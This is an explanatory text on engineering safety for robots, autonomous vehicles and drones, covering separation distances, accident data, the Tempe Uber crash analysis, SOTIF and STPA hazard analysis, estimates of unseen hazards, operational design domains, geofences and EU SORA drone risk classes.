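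Bajrami and colleagues measured this trade-off in two working robot cells. Their camera recorded where people stood and walked over several shifts. Software replayed those movements against different protective zones and counted the stops each would have caused. People mostly stayed in a small area in front of the workpiece and seldom entered large parts of the zone. In one cell, the method reduced the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m while still meeting the separation requirement. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. The camera only produced a proposal for the safety engineer to review, so errors in its tracking could not directly affect the safety functions.

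The 9% is a rough estimate of the loss a worst-case zone can cause, since the researchers tested their method in only two cells and could not publish the full data. They also cite a controller that continuously adjusts the zones, which cut total task time by up to 60.8% compared with a static version of ISO/TS 15066. That test assumed near-perfect detection of people, so the figure probably overstates the gain in a real factory.

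### When the robot may touch someone

Some robots work so close to people that requiring even a short separation distance would keep stopping them. ISO/TS 15066 also permits power and force limiting, which lets a robot touch a person if the contact stays below set limits on force and pressure. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) notes that an annex lists these limits. Designers need the pressure limit as well as the force limit because a narrow edge can injure someone at a force that a flat pad would spread harmlessly.

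Engineers turn the force limit into a speed limit for the arm. The model in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) treats each body region as a spring and limits the energy that the robot may transfer to it. The maximum speed is then

v_max = F_max × √((1/m_r + 1/m_h) / k)

where F_max is the force limit for the body region, k is its spring constant, m_r is the effective mass of the robot and m_h is the effective mass of the body region.

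If, for example, a hand has a force limit of 150 N, a spring constant of 50,000 N/m and an effective mass m_h of 2.5 kg, an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg may hit it at up to 0.47 m/s. This is less than a tenth of the 5 m/s that the fast arm could reach. If the hand is trapped against a table, it can't recoil, so m_h becomes effectively infinite and the speed limit falls to 0.21 m/s. Even this limit ignores the force that the motors continue to apply.

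Force limits work best for light arms with rounded tools. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, warns that even robots with payloads as low as 3 kg can be used in very dangerous applications. An arm that is harmless with a soft gripper becomes dangerous with a knife, so the designers have to assess it again with each new tool.

### Closed zones for trains and mine trucks

Some controlled zones, such as driverless metro lines, are many kilometres long. The trains run in tunnels, on viaducts or between fences, and many lines have platform doors that open only when a train is standing behind them. Some lines instead have detectors that stop approaching trains when someone enters the track. A metro train at full speed needs far more distance to stop than the cart, so its safety depends much more on keeping people off the track than on detecting them from the train.

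Autonomous mine trucks also depend on access control. The mine operator closes off the haul roads and loading areas where the trucks run, and lets other vehicles in only through controlled entry points. Crewed vehicles inside carry transmitters that report their positions, and the control system keeps the trucks clear of them. The trucks also have sensors to detect obstacles without transmitters, such as fallen rock.

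Access control makes it easier to know who might be in front of an autonomous truck, because the operator has a list, but the list has to be right. A surveyor who drives in with a faulty transmitter is in more danger than someone on an ordinary site, since everyone assumes that the system knows where he is. Access control also doesn't protect against the effects of rain, and a truck that skids on a wet road may need more distance to stop than the designers allowed for.

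The cart's hall is a small version of such a zone. Its owner can route visitors around the aisles, mark the crossings and train each new picker before the first shift. These measures make it less likely that someone will enter the 3.6 m unexpectedly, but they don't shorten that distance.

### Standards and accident data

In February 2025, ISO (2025) published a new edition of ISO 10218-2, its standard on industrial robot applications, which has 223 pages, up from 72. Part 1, on the robots themselves, grew from 50 pages to 95. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists among the changes two classes of robot with different functional safety requirements, a test for the maximum force of robots in the class with less demanding requirements, and requirements for cybersecurity. ISO also added the requirements for collaborative robots from ISO/TS 15066 to the main standard. ANSI notes that the corresponding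 American standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, replaced the 2012 edition.

The American standard series R15.08 covers mobile robots in factories. Its third part, published in 2026, sets out the duties of companies that use the robots, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026). This part matters because a mobile robot's surroundings change after delivery, and the company using it is usually the first to know.

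The longer standards show that engineers have worked out the method in detail, but accident data are better evidence of whether it protects people. The most encouraging figures come from *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), which identified 1,076 robot-related injury claims. Annual claims fell by 51% over the period, and claims for injuries that kept people off work for at least eight days fell by 61%. About 85% of all the claims were for less serious injuries. Nearly a third came from overexertion, slips, trips and falls, which guards around a moving arm do little to prevent.

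Suresh and colleagues suggest that newer safety standards may have contributed to the fall in claims. This is plausible, but they counted claims without adjusting for the number of robots or the hours people worked near them. How much the fences helped is also unclear. About 14% of the claims involved caged robots and 31% uncaged ones, but the descriptions of the remaining 55% did not give enough information to tell whether the robot was caged.

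Deaths are much rarer. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 in 26 years, spread fairly evenly over the period. Annual robot installations worldwide grew about eightfold over roughly the same years, so the risk per robot has probably fallen, although Layne did not calculate a rate. Layne searched for keywords in short accident descriptions, which probably missed some deaths.

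Stationary robots were involved in 34 of the 41 deaths and mobile robots in seven. Four deaths involved robotic forklifts. Mobile robots account for a larger share of recent severe injuries. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 severe accidents in reports to OSHA from 2015 to 2022, 23 of them with mobile robots. The accidents with mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet, while stationary robots often amputated fingers. None of these sources gives the hours that mobile robots operated, so they cannot show whether a driverless truck is safer than a fixed arm or a forklift with a driver.

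### How mature barriers fail

Maintenance is the clearest weakness. Layne found that the descriptions of 24 of the 41 deaths mentioned it. Where they specified the work, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In one case, a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when the vehicle started again and crushed him. A fence can't protect someone who has to work inside it. Their safety depends on switching off the power and locking the switch so that nobody can turn the power back on.

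Experience does not reliably prevent such accidents. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes a die-cast operator with 15 years' experience whom many considered one of the most adept at working with the plant's two robots. In 1984, a robot pinned him against a "safety pole". According to Layne, he had entered the cell without shutting off the power.

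Many accidents also happen during brief interventions that workers may not think of as maintenance. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, analysed 369 robot injuries in Korea from 2009 to 2019. Maintenance accounted for 43%. Another 46% happened during operation, typically when something unusual came up, such as when someone tried to remove a foreign object without properly stopping the robot. Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the injuries directly to unsafe behaviour. They then examined three industry risk assessments, which listed 70 hazards in total, and found that none of the assessments considered the operators' personal characteristics.

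The label "unsafe behaviour" can hide a design problem, though. If restarting the line after stopping a robot takes ten minutes, people will be tempted to reach in while it runs. The same temptation leads them to bypass interlocks, for instance by fixing a spare magnet to the switch so the controller registers an open gate as closed. ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks, includes measures against this, but making the gate less of a nuisance is probably just as important.

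People can bypass detection zones too. DGUV's researchers asked 43 schoolchildren aged at least 14 to crawl under an invisible detection zone. 41 managed it at a height of 300 mm, which the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 allowed, but only one did at 200 mm. The 2025 edition sets 200 mm as the normal limit where a device only has to detect a whole body entering, and permits 300 mm only if the risk assessment justifies it. In the earlier test with the virtual robot, some people kept well away from the zone and others repeatedly entered it. A warning area outside the zone reduced intrusions more than floor markings did.

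Sensors can miss even someone who follows the rules. A camera above a robot cannot detect a hand underneath a large box, so DGUV recommends treating any object that blocks the camera's view as an intrusion. Similarly, a horizontal scanner on a cart can miss a person who leans into the cart's path above the beam. In one of the Ohio claims, a worker reached under an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel ran over his hand.

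Changes to the layout can create blind spots after the designers have finished. If the warehouse manager adds a rack beside a crossing, the scanner may detect pickers at 2 m instead of 3.6 m, while the cart still approaches at 1.5 m/s. The cart's self-tests find no fault because nothing in it has failed. Someone has to notice the change and repeat the risk assessment, which companies are often reluctant to do. Bajrami and colleagues could not recruit any factories beyond the first two, and even those were reluctant to alter a safety concept that had passed its acceptance tests, because any alteration meant a new risk assessment.

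## Finding the hazards of an open environment before use

A fixed risk assessment covers only the hazards its designers have listed. In a warehouse, designers can find hazards by walking the aisles and talking to the staff, and they can do this again when someone moves a rack. A public road has far more hazards to list, and a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows that designers can miss ordinary ones.

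### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s) under street lighting, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software then kept changing its classification of her.

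| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
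| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving sideways. Instead, it predicted her path from a typical goal for each class. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would continue along that lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian because, according to the NTSB, she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

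The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car could have avoided it only by braking harder than its design limits allowed. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. After the pause, the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, since Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The operator, distracted by her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

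The car had detected her early enough to stop. At 3.9 seconds it was still about 74 m away, and a stop from that speed takes about 42 m within the software's ordinary limits (at most 7 m/s² of braking, building up at 5 m/s³). The car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. A higher integrity level for the brakes or the lidar, the laser sensor on the roof, would have made no difference, because both were working.

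The hazard was already familiar to Uber. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and their training included dummies that moved like pedestrians. Uber relied on the operator to handle what the software could not. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment procedures among the contributing factors.

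Uber later revised its software to allow for pedestrians crossing mid-block, keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and remove the pause. In Uber's simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. Volvo, which built the car, simulated the same crash with its standard emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's results are probably optimistic because it assumed ideal sensors, but they suggest that a second barrier built on different assumptions would have been worth keeping.

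### Hazards without a failure

Carmakers who follow ISO 26262 look for malfunctions that make a vehicle depart from its intended behaviour, and they assume that the intended behaviour is safe. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers hazards that arise without any malfunction and calls their causes functional insufficiencies.

An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the designers asked for, such as the missing rule about jaywalkers. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what a component can do, such as a camera that cannot detect a dark coat at dusk. Either may stay harmless for years until a triggering condition, a particular feature of a situation, makes the system behave dangerously. In Tempe, that condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

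Suppose the delivery cart's designers specify that it keeps its speed when passing stationary objects beside its path, since bollards and lamp posts do not move. This rule becomes dangerous when a child who has been standing still next to a bollard runs into the path, even though the scanner measures the distance correctly, the brakes work, and the cart does what its designers specified.

The distinction between functional insufficiencies and ordinary faults is partly a convention. ISO's 2021 draft of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, but separates them because they require different measures. The distinction is useful because a search for failures starts with a component that breaks, so it will not find a missing rule.

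As with machinery, ISO's standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, but it excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. ISO wrote it for series-production road vehicles, so the cart's designers could use its method but not claim compliance.

### Known and unknown scenarios

A scenario in SOTIF is a sequence of scenes and events, such as a child stepping out from behind a van while the cart approaches. Engineers sort scenarios into four areas:

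| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: an adult walks towards the cart in daylight, and it stops | Area 2: a child stands still beside a bollard, and the cart passes at full speed |
| Unknown | Area 4: situations nobody has considered, in which the cart would behave safely | Area 3: situations nobody has considered, in which it would not |

Developers shrink area 2, the known hazardous scenarios, by changing the system's design or restricting its use. They shrink area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios, by analysing and testing the system to find them. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) describes minimising area 3 as the goal of the SOTIF standard, ISO 21448.

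*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of an area in the diagram represents the number of scenarios, not their risk. The cart's designers might reduce the risk less by discovering 50 strange scenarios than by correcting the rule about children beside bollards.

ISO expects engineers to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and to use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough, but it leaves open how they should measure this. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, ISO suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk but does not give figures such as the number and probability of hazardous scenarios. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) adds that the term "hazardous event" can be interpreted in two ways. Two companies that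 count different things as hazardous events cannot compare their rates.

### STPA on the delivery cart

Two older methods of finding hazards remain in wide use. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers ask how each component could fail and what would follow. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry, a team applies guidewords such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each flow in a plant. Both can reveal a great deal about the cart's brakes, but neither naturally leads engineers to consider the case where the brakes work perfectly but receive no command.

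System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control instead. Analysts begin with the loss they want to prevent and the hazardous state that could lead to it. Here, the loss is an injury to a pedestrian, and the hazardous state is the cart being closer to a person in its path than its stopping distance.

They then draw the control loop. The cart's controller sends commands to the motor, steering and brakes. Sensors send back information about the cart's speed and surroundings, which the controller uses to maintain a process model, an internal picture of where people are and where they are going. The diagram should also include pedestrians, because they change course when they notice the cart.

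The next step is to ask how each command could be unsafe. STPA offers four possibilities, and for the brake command they might look like this:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example on the street |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | A child comes out from behind a parked van, and the cart keeps going |
| The controller gives it when it is dangerous | The cart stops on a crossing just as the traffic gets a green light |
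| The controller gives it too early or too late | The cart waits to brake until a wheelchair is already in its path |
| The controller ends it too soon or continues it too long | The cart moves off after one child has passed, and a second runs after the first |

Finally, the analysts look for what might cause each unsafe command. The cart could keep going because the van hides the child, the software has classified the child as a suitcase, or the brake command arrives but the wheels slide on wet leaves. The analysts turn these findings into design constraints, such as requiring that the cart can always stop within the distance its sensors show to be clear. If a child could come out 0.5 m ahead, the cart may pass the van at no more than 0.76 m/s, about half its top speed.

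An analyst who applied the same questions to the Tempe car would quickly have reached "the car does not brake for a person crossing the road", and then asked what could make the process model wrong. The analyst might well have gone on to ask what happens to an object's history when its class changes. But someone would still have had to think of a person crossing away from a crosswalk. The four possibilities cover every way of giving a command wrongly, but analysts have to identify the situations in which it would be wrong.

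An annex to ISO's SOTIF standard illustrates STPA as one way to find triggering conditions. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) applies STPA to an autonomous vehicle to check whether it suits that purpose. STPA is attractive because engineers can start it in the concept phase, when changing a rule costs much less than after road tests.

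### Surveying everything on the pavement

Designers naturally think about the objects a machine needs for its task, which for the cart are the pavement, kerbs, crossings and customer's door. But the cart will also have to cope with many things that have nothing to do with the delivery.

*Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) presents a method for mobile robots that begins with a survey of the surroundings. Analysts list everything the robot might encounter, including things unrelated to its task, and then ask what interaction each could require. The researchers tried the method in several small trials at Bristol Robotics Laboratory in 2011 and 2012. The trials show that people can use the method but provide little evidence of how many hazards it misses.

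On the cart's street, a survey might produce the following entries:

- A dog on a long lead. The scanner may detect the dog and its owner but miss the thin lead between them.
- A glass bus shelter. The laser beam can pass through the glass, so the cart may plan a route through it.
- A café table. The scanner detects four thin legs with apparently free space between them, while the table top is level with the load.
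- A person asleep in a doorway, with feet across the pavement below the height of the scanner's beam.

None of these would appear in a description of the delivery task, but someone walking down the street with a notebook would readily notice them. Such a walk is one of the easier ways to improve the list.

However, a team that surveys the site on a Tuesday morning in May won't find wet leaves, Christmas market stalls or the crowd after a football match. The designers need to come back at other times of day and year, and they should probably ask people who are often there, such as the postman, what hazards they have seen.

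### Interactions and decisions in the SACE guidance

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas. The University of York published version 1.1 in July 2026. The first three stages of the guidance lead from a description of the surroundings to requirements for how the machine must behave.

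In stage 1, the designers state which tasks the machine performs by itself and describe the surroundings in an operational domain model, similar to an operational design domain. They then list the scenarios that can occur there. Choosing the level of detail is the difficult part. For an office robot, "wall" is too coarse if some walls are translucent and its lidar can't detect them. For a shuttle bus among pedestrians, children and adults need separate entries.

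Adding more detail soon produces too many combinations to manage. If the cart's designers distinguish six types of pedestrian, four surfaces, three levels of light, four kinds of weather and three crowd densities, they have 864 combinations. Adding another attribute with five values raises the number to 4,320.

Stage 2 is about interactions and decisions. The designers break each scenario into steps and mark the points where the machine must establish a fact, such as whether there is an obstacle in its path, and the points where it must choose an action. At each choice they compare the real situation with the machine's "belief state", its internal estimate of the situation, and go through the available actions. For the cart, part of the table would be:

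| Is someone about to enter the cart's path? | The cart's estimate | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Continue | Collision |
| Yes | Yes | Slow down | Less severe collision |
| Yes | Yes | Stop | Safe, unless the cart blocks the way |
| Yes | No | Continue | Collision |
| No | Yes | Stop | A cyclist close behind may run into the cart |
| No | No | Continue | Safe |

False alarms also belong on the list of hazards. Hawkins and colleagues note that a car that stops at a roundabout for no reason may cause a rear-end collision.

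They define a hazardous scenario by what the machine is doing, the state of the surroundings and the decision the machine makes. They leave out the machine's belief state because it is only a hypothetical cause. For the Tempe crash, the entry would be that the car follows its lane, a person crosses in front of it, and the car maintains its speed. The entry would be the same whether the software had classified the person as a bicycle or a vehicle. The advantage is that designers can record the dangerous decision without foreseeing every software error that could cause it.

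Stage 3 turns the hazardous scenarios into a safe operating concept. The concept contains requirements for the machine as a whole, such as "the cart shall give way to anyone about to enter its path", and may include tighter operating limits after a fault. It also needs a definition of "sufficiently safe", which Hawkins and colleagues leave to other guidance. Stage 7 covers machines that stray outside their domain.

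The guidance is inconsistent about completeness. Hawkins and colleagues state that an urban street has too many scenarios for anyone to specify exhaustively. Yet the main claim in the stage 2 safety argument template is that all hazardous scenarios have been identified. The accompanying text requires only that designers identify them "sufficiently", which is more defensible. A company that fills in the template as printed for a street would be making a claim that the guidance elsewhere rules out.

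### Judging which method finds more

Comparing FMEA, HAZOP, STPA and an environment survey by counting the hazards each finds on the same machine can be misleading, because analysts group hazards differently. One analyst writes "cart hits pedestrian" while another writes separate entries for children, wheelchair users and people carrying ladders. According to the University of York's *Identifying hazards*, results also depend on the study's scope, the time available and the experience of its leader. A skilled team may easily do better with an old method than beginners would with a new one.

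A fair comparison would give teams of similar experience the same system and the same number of hours, and would match their entries before counting. Designers can then use the overlap to estimate how many hazards both teams missed. Suppose one team analyses the cart with STPA and finds 40 hazards, while another uses FMEA and finds 30, of which 20 are on both lists. The STPA team found two thirds of the FMEA team's hazards. If it also found two thirds of all hazards, there are 60 in total. Together the teams found 50, so about ten are missing from both lists.

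This estimate depends on the teams searching independently, which they rarely do. A team using FMEA tends to find worn brake pads and a team using STPA tends to find stops in the wrong place, so their lists overlap less than chance would suggest and the estimate comes out too high. If both teams consist of engineers who have never walked with a guide dog, they will miss the same hazards and the estimate will be too low. The cart's designers would want FMEA for the hardware, STPA or the York tables for the cart's decisions, and a survey to supply the situations.

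### Estimating what the testers have not met

Road tests offer another way to find out how much is missing. If testers keep meeting new kinds of surprise, there must be many more to come. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked out how to put a number on this during their work on German ciphers in the Second World War. As *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) explains, the estimate is

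probability that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ U / n

where n is the number of observations so far and U is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once.

Suppose testers drive the cart 2,000 km through streets and log 200 surprises, which are situations that were not on the designers' list. They sort them into 30 kinds, 12 of which occurred only once. An estimated 12 / 200, or about 6%, of future surprises will then be of a kind that nobody has logged. This works because each of those 12 surprises would have been new to someone who had logged the other 199, while none of the remaining 188 would have been.

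The cart meets a surprise every 10 km on average, so the testers should expect a new kind about every 167 km. They can also make this estimate for hazardous kinds alone. If three of the 12 were hazardous, a new hazardous kind should turn up about every 667 km. A fleet that covers 1,000 km a day would at first meet one or two a day, which is a good reason to continue testing.

The estimate is rough when there are few surprises. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives its worst-case mean squared error as about 0.61 / n, where n is the number of surprises. For 200 surprises, that is an error of roughly 5.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the 6% estimate. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 610,000 surprises. These figures are for the least favourable distribution of surprises, and the error for the cart may be much smaller.

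The formula also assumes that all observations are independent and come from the same distribution. If the testers drove only in May, it estimates only how many unseen situations are left in May. Seeing a rare situation once may not be enough for designers to be confident that the cart handles it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the method to include situations observed fewer than a chosen number of times, not just those never observed.

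A greater difficulty is a long tail, a very large number of hazard types that are each extremely rare. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrates it with two imaginary fleets. In both, a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and the developers test for a billion miles.

- With 100 kinds of surprise, each occurs about ten times during the tests. The developers can find them all and, with luck, fix them.
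- With 100,000 kinds, the developers meet only about 1% of them. After they have fixed all of these, the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

The formula would give an accurate warning for the fleet with 100,000 kinds of surprise. Nearly all of the roughly 1,000 surprises it met would be the only one of their kind, so the estimate would be about 99%. But the developers can't use the formula to identify the other 99,000 kinds, and fixing the ones they have already met hardly helps.

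The estimate fails when testers meet no hazardous surprises. Suppose after years of improvements the cart has 10,000 hazardous kinds left, each of which it meets once in a billion kilometres. Together they occur once every 100,000 km. In another 2,000 km of tests, the testers have a 98% chance of meeting none of them, in which case the formula gives zero. A fleet of 1,000 carts that each cover 20 km a day would meet one every five days. Fixing one kind after it occurs would remove only a ten-thousandth of the remaining risk. Proving that very rare events are rare enough takes enormous test distances. The same problem arises when these systems need approval.

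### Complete enough, or never complete

*Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the automotive standards association ASAM, takes the optimistic position. It says developers should prove that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to encounter further unsafe ones. On this view, the list of known scenarios does not have to be complete.

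Statistics can support a claim that a dataset covers every scenario category, but only down to a stated frequency. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) treats categories like pictures collected for an album and calculates how many scenarios a dataset needs before it probably contains every category above a chosen frequency. If a category makes up one in 1,000 scenarios, a sample of 3,000 independent scenarios has about a 5% chance of missing it. If there were 1,000 such categories, a 95% chance of including them all would take about 9,900 scenarios. These figures don't cover categories that occur once in a million scenarios, however severe they are.

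Developers also have to make use of the data they collect. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) separates two questions: whether the driving data contain all the relevant details of the operating domain, and whether the scenarios that engineers extract from the data describe everything relevant in them. Uber seems to have failed on the second question. After 50,000 trips along the route, its operators had plenty of experience of jaywalkers, but the design took no account of it, so better statistics on unseen hazards would not have helped.

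There are also strong reasons to doubt that every hazard can be found before use. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) concludes that systematic methods can control the gaps in experts' lists but cannot guarantee that the lists are complete. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) object more broadly that industry standards concentrate on specific, identified hazards and carry over assumptions from human-supervised vehicles, as in the controllability rating in ISO 26262.

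Koopman adds in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that many surprises are new combinations of familiar things. For example, a person with a hand on a stop sign may be a pedestrian leaning on a fixed pole or a construction worker holding the sign. The car should stop for the pedestrian, wait for them to cross, and then go, but it must stay where it is for the worker until the sign is turned round. Training data may contain plenty of people, poles and signs and still lack examples that show this difference. Even after developers find a surprise, retraining sometimes fails to correct the behaviour.

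Even so, Koopman asks only whether developers can catch enough surprises for the remaining risk to be acceptable, not whether they can list them all. He thinks robotaxi developers have not yet reached that point and are easily a decade from it, if they can reach it at all. This is an experienced critic's judgement, based on recalls and news reports rather than a measured rate, but the arithmetic of the long tail makes it plausible.

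Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear whether the list contains harmful outcomes or the situations that lead to them. A careful team could probably list nearly all the outcomes, such as the cart running into someone, forcing someone into traffic, dropping its load or catching fire, but there is no obvious end to the situations that lead to them. A claim that the list of situations is complete enough is credible only if it is limited to a stated place, period and minimum frequency.

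The designers can use the short list to protect people in situations missing from the long one. If the cart always travels slowly enough to stop within the distance its scanner shows to be clear, it is safer around the child behind the van and also around a runaway pram that nobody thought of. The rule depends on the scanner, though, so it won't stop the cart from hitting the glass bus shelter if the cart wrongly registers the space behind the glass as free.

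## Limiting where and when the system may operate

Designers can reduce the number of situations they must assess by restricting where and when the system operates. The owner of a robot cell decides the exposure and operating conditions, so designers know both. On a street, designers can only choose places and times when conditions are usually mild and try to keep the machine within those limits.

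The cart's designers could cut the 864 combinations of pedestrian, surface, light, weather and crowd to 288 by keeping the cart indoors after dark, in snow and on match days. This would remove one of three levels of light, one of four kinds of weather and one of three crowd densities. All six types of pedestrian would remain, because the company cannot ban children or blind people from the pavement.

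### How designers write an operational design domain

California's rules define an operational design domain (ODD) as the domain in which an automated system "is designed to properly operate". It includes the area, types of road, speeds, weather and time of day. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing by Alphabet's driverless taxi company, contains the ODD that California has approved for its vehicles:

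| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Roads | All types, including freeways, rural roads and parking lots |
| Speed | All speed limits |
| Weather | All rain and fog, but no driverless operation with widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Time | Day and night |
| Area | The areas marked on two maps, for northern and southern California |

Only the maps and the exclusion of snow and ice restrict the taxis much. However, Waymo may tighten the limits for some or all of its vehicles at any time, for example around certain road features or in certain weather. This lets the company react quickly to a new problem, but outsiders cannot tell from the approved operational design domain (ODD) where the taxis will drive on a given day.

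An ODD is useful only if someone can check whether its conditions hold. Two engineers may disagree about "light rain", but a rain gauge settles whether more than 2 mm an hour is falling. For the cart, the designers might write:

| Condition | Limit | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Pavements on four named streets | Map and satellite positioning |
| Time | 9:00 to 15:00 on school days, when most children are indoors | Clock |
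| Rain | At most 2 mm an hour | Rain gauge at the depot |
| Surface | No ice or wet leaves | A worker walks the route each morning |
| Crowd | At most ten people within 10 m | The cart's scanner |
| Roadworks | None on the route | The council's list of planned works |

The clock will hardly ever be wrong. The worker may find the pavement dry at eight, but the wind may bring down leaves at eleven. The council's list omits the gas company's emergency repair, so the cart may reach a hole in the pavement while every check shows it is inside its ODD.

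### How a geofence works

A geofence is a boundary on a digital map, together with software that repeatedly checks the machine's position and stops or turns the machine before it crosses. The software must allow for positioning error and stopping distance. If the cart's satellite positioning can be off by 3 m and the cart needs 1.35 m to stop, it has to start braking 4.35 m before the boundary.

With a position error of 3 m, the software cannot tell whether the cart is on a 2 m pavement or on the road next to it. The geofence keeps the cart in the right street, but the cart needs other sensors to stay on the pavement.

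Operators can change a geofence within minutes, and California uses this in emergencies. Officials may send a company an electronic geofence, and the company must direct its vehicles to comply within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Vehicles already inside must leave and no others may enter, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. This should work well for a house fire that lasts three hours. It is less useful on a freeway, where a car at 65 mph (29 m/s) covers about 3.5 km in two minutes, and someone at the scene must first find time to request the geofence.

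### How European rules assess a drone flight

The EU's drone rules are the most complete system of operating limits. They have three categories: "open" for low-risk flights that need no authorisation, "certified" for flights about as risky as those of crewed aircraft, and "specific" for those in between. In the specific category, operators assess each kind of flight with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, a group of aviation authorities, developed SORA, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted version 2.5 in September 2025.

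EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) contains the method and its safety targets, which apply to people who have nothing to do with the flight:

- On the ground, fewer than one death per million flight hours.
- In the air, fewer than one collision with a crewed aircraft per 10 million flight hours where pilots mostly keep themselves apart, which is mainly in uncontrolled airspace.
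- Where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, fewer than one such collision per billion flight hours.

EASA assumed that society accepts the risk crewed aviation poses to third parties, and chose these values so that drones would pose no greater risk. Because the targets are per flight hour, the number of permitted deaths grows with traffic. If 2,000 drones each flew 500 hours a year, they could kill nearly one person a year and still meet the ground target.

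Suppose the cart company also wants to fly small parcels across town by drone. The drone is 2 m across and has a top speed of 30 m/s. It flies out of the pilot's sight, at heights of up to 100 m, over a suburb with up to 4,000 people per square kilometre.

#### Risk to people on the ground

In step 1, the company describes the flight and draws three nested zones. The drone normally stays in the innermost zone, the flight geography. If it strays into the surrounding contingency volume, the pilot should still be able to bring it back. If that fails, the drone should come down within the ground risk buffer, which by a simple 1-to-1 rule is about as wide as the height at which the drone flies above the ground.

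Step 2 gives the flight an intrinsic ground risk class. These are the classes for the three smallest sizes of drone:

| Population density (people/km²) | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground area | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Below 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Below 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Below 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Below 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Below 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
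| Above 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA |

The parcel drone is in class 6. The company has to base the class on the most densely populated part of the zones, so a single block of flats could move the whole route into class 7. It must also use the drone's top speed, even if it plans to fly more slowly, because an out-of-control drone may exceed the planned speed.

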